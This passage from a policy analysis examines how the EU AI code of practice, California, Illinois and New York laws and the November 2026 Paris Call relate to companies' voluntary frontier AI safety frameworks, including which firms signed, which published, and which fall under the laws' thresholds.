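The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No large Chinese developer is on the list. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed at least that chapter, including Mistral and IBM, two of the eight holdouts. A company that signed may not need a framework, because the chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that it would cover about five to fifteen companies.

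Meta has a public framework but declined to sign the EU code of practice. It still has to obey the AI Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers outside the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Mistral signed the code but has no public framework.

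Mistral's position is possible because the code requires more disclosure to regulators than to the public. A signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access to its framework within five business days of approving it internally. The signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and doesn't have to publish one if its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, certain existing models. CSET criticised this for sharply limiting public scrutiny.

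If Mistral's Large 4 exceeds the European threshold and its preview on 6 October 2026 counted as placing it on the market, the code required Mistral to have an approved framework two weeks earlier, by 22 September, and to show it to the AI Office by 29 September. Mistral could have met both deadlines without publishing the framework, so nobody outside the company and the AI Office can tell whether it met them.

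The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it has few people to check the answers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 staff, whereas the drafters of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Safety unit.

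### Dating the revisions against the laws

The timing of a revision is weak evidence that a law caused it, because there are so many legal dates. Between 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026, the European duties took effect and then became enforceable, California's law took effect, and governors signed the California law, the Illinois law and both versions of the New York law. About 77 percent of the days in that year fall within 30 days of at least one of these seven events. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect two days after the governor of Illinois signed SB 315. That is surely a coincidence, since the Illinois framework duty does not begin until 2028.

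A document's content is a better guide, and two companies made the link to a law themselves. xAI's version from the end of December 2025 states that it complies with California's law, which took effect within days. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out how its practices align with the European code just before enforcement began.

Meta published its first framework a week before the Paris summit and almost eleven months before California required one, so the law cannot be why Meta has a framework. Meta's second version is dated 7 April 2026, 96 days after the requirement took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that this version describes risks in more detail but weakens the pledge to pause.

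This combination fits what the law requires. California requires a company to describe how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, but not to promise to pause. The European code restricts release, but Meta never signed it. Still, the law is at most a partial explanation. Competition could account for the weaker pledge, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weakened their pledges too, even though all three had signed the European code.

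Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, about two weeks before California's law took effect, and METR's index lists a version from March 2026. This is the clearest case of a company writing a new document because of a law, since Anthropic already had a fuller, voluntary framework and wrote the second one to comply.

Having two documents limits a company's legal risk. Once a law requires a company to follow its published framework, every extra promise in that framework adds risk, so a cautious lawyer would put the minimum there and the more ambitious commitments in a separate voluntary policy. The law still applies to the voluntary policy in part. The Illinois act, which closely tracks California's, also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, although breaking a voluntary promise is not the same as lying about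 it.

Anthropic kept revising its main policy after it wrote a separate one to comply with the law, so the law seems to have set a minimum for what the company publishes without replacing the main policy or stopping the company from revising it.

### Law as the norm's success

Finnemore and Sikkink expect most new norms to enter formal rules before they cascade, although the rules can come later, as they did with women's suffrage. On this view, the laws are a sign that the norm succeeded. A practice that a few developers invented in 2023 became a promise in Seoul and then a legal duty in Europe and three American states.

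The best support for this reading comes from CSIS, which compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that all of them call for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and mitigation. The American bills that stayed close to what companies were already doing became law, while the strictest failed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Voluntary frameworks made the later laws easier to pass because legislators could require what leading companies had shown to be feasible.

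But the analogy with treaties is flawed, because a state that joins a treaty accepts the rule for itself, whereas a legislature imposes its rule on someone else. SB 53 is therefore evidence that California's lawmakers accepted the norm, but much weaker evidence that developers did. If there is a cascade, it may be among legislatures. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 only 280 days after California's governor signed SB 53, and similar bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

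### Law as a replacement for voluntary adoption

The other reading is that legislators took over a voluntary practice that had stopped spreading. No signatory published a first framework between March and December 2025, the last months before the first American legal duty began. The laws then gave existing adopters reasons to revise their documents but brought in no known new adopters. Companies also support modest laws for reasons such as avoiding stricter ones, so a law that resembles industry practice may reflect effective lobbying as much as a shared standard.

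The two readings predict different behaviour from companies that can choose whether to publish.

| Evidence | If the norm is spreading | If law has replaced it | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdouts that no law obliges to publish | They publish anyway | They don't | No known case |
| Adopters that the American laws don't cover | They keep their frameworks up to date | They let them lapse | Naver revised its framework in 2026 |
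| Covered companies | They promise more than the law requires | They cut back to the legal minimum | Mixed |
| Frameworks after a law falls | They stay | They shrink or disappear | Untested |

Mistral is the most informative case in the first row. It may already have written a framework to meet its legal duty in Europe, in which case publishing would take little more than removing sensitive details. If it has a framework and still keeps it private, the effort of drafting can't be the reason. That would suggest Mistral feels no strong pressure from its peers to publish. Naver is weaker evidence for peer influence, because South Korea has its own AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

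American politics could provide the test missing from the last row. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. If a federal law removed the state duties without replacing them and companies still kept detailed public frameworks, that would be good evidence of a norm that no longer needs legal support.

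### Which holdouts the laws reach

The American laws probably don't cover Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, the three Chinese holdouts that matter most. A company has to exceed both a $500 million revenue threshold and a computing threshold, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far below the first. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's positions are less clear. Alibaba, IBM and Samsung easily have enough revenue, so their coverage would depend on the computing threshold. A law in California or New York is also hard to enforce against a company that only posts weights online from China.

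Mistral probably falls between the European and California computing thresholds. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. If each performed about 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for a recent chip, they would reach the European threshold in about a month and the California one in about ten months. By this rough estimate, Mistral could have to show regulators a framework under European law without having to publish one under California law for the same model.

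The revenue threshold also exempts some companies that may later lead the field. Under the Illinois law, a developer with a large enough model but less than $500 million in revenue has to produce only a short transparency report when it releases the model. Safe Superintelligence plans no product before superintelligence, so it could stay below that revenue for years.

The European law has the widest reach, since it applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based. It could cover Chinese open-weight models if they exceed the threshold, but their developers have not signed the code, and Europe cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The publicly known inquiries so far concern adopters. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

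### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, restored some of the diplomatic pressure that the summits had lost. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. By the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, not including Sakana AI.

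The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, and they credit the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork. Developers also commit to disclosing known risks and to building ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training. That phrase excludes weights that others have downloaded, so Mistral can sign without changing how it releases models. The companies also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This somewhat supports the view that the laws are a success for the norm, because companies are publicly accepting that governments may set the standard.

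The Paris Call asks companies to publish non-sensitive results of their evaluations, but it does not ask them to publish their safety frameworks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the Call sets no shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak to be effective.

The Paris Call's membership is also narrower than Seoul's. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed the Seoul commitments, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers did not sign, nor did the American or Chinese government. Google and Meta still have safety frameworks, but their absence shows that two of the largest developers could stay out of a public declaration on AI safety while some of their closest competitors joined.
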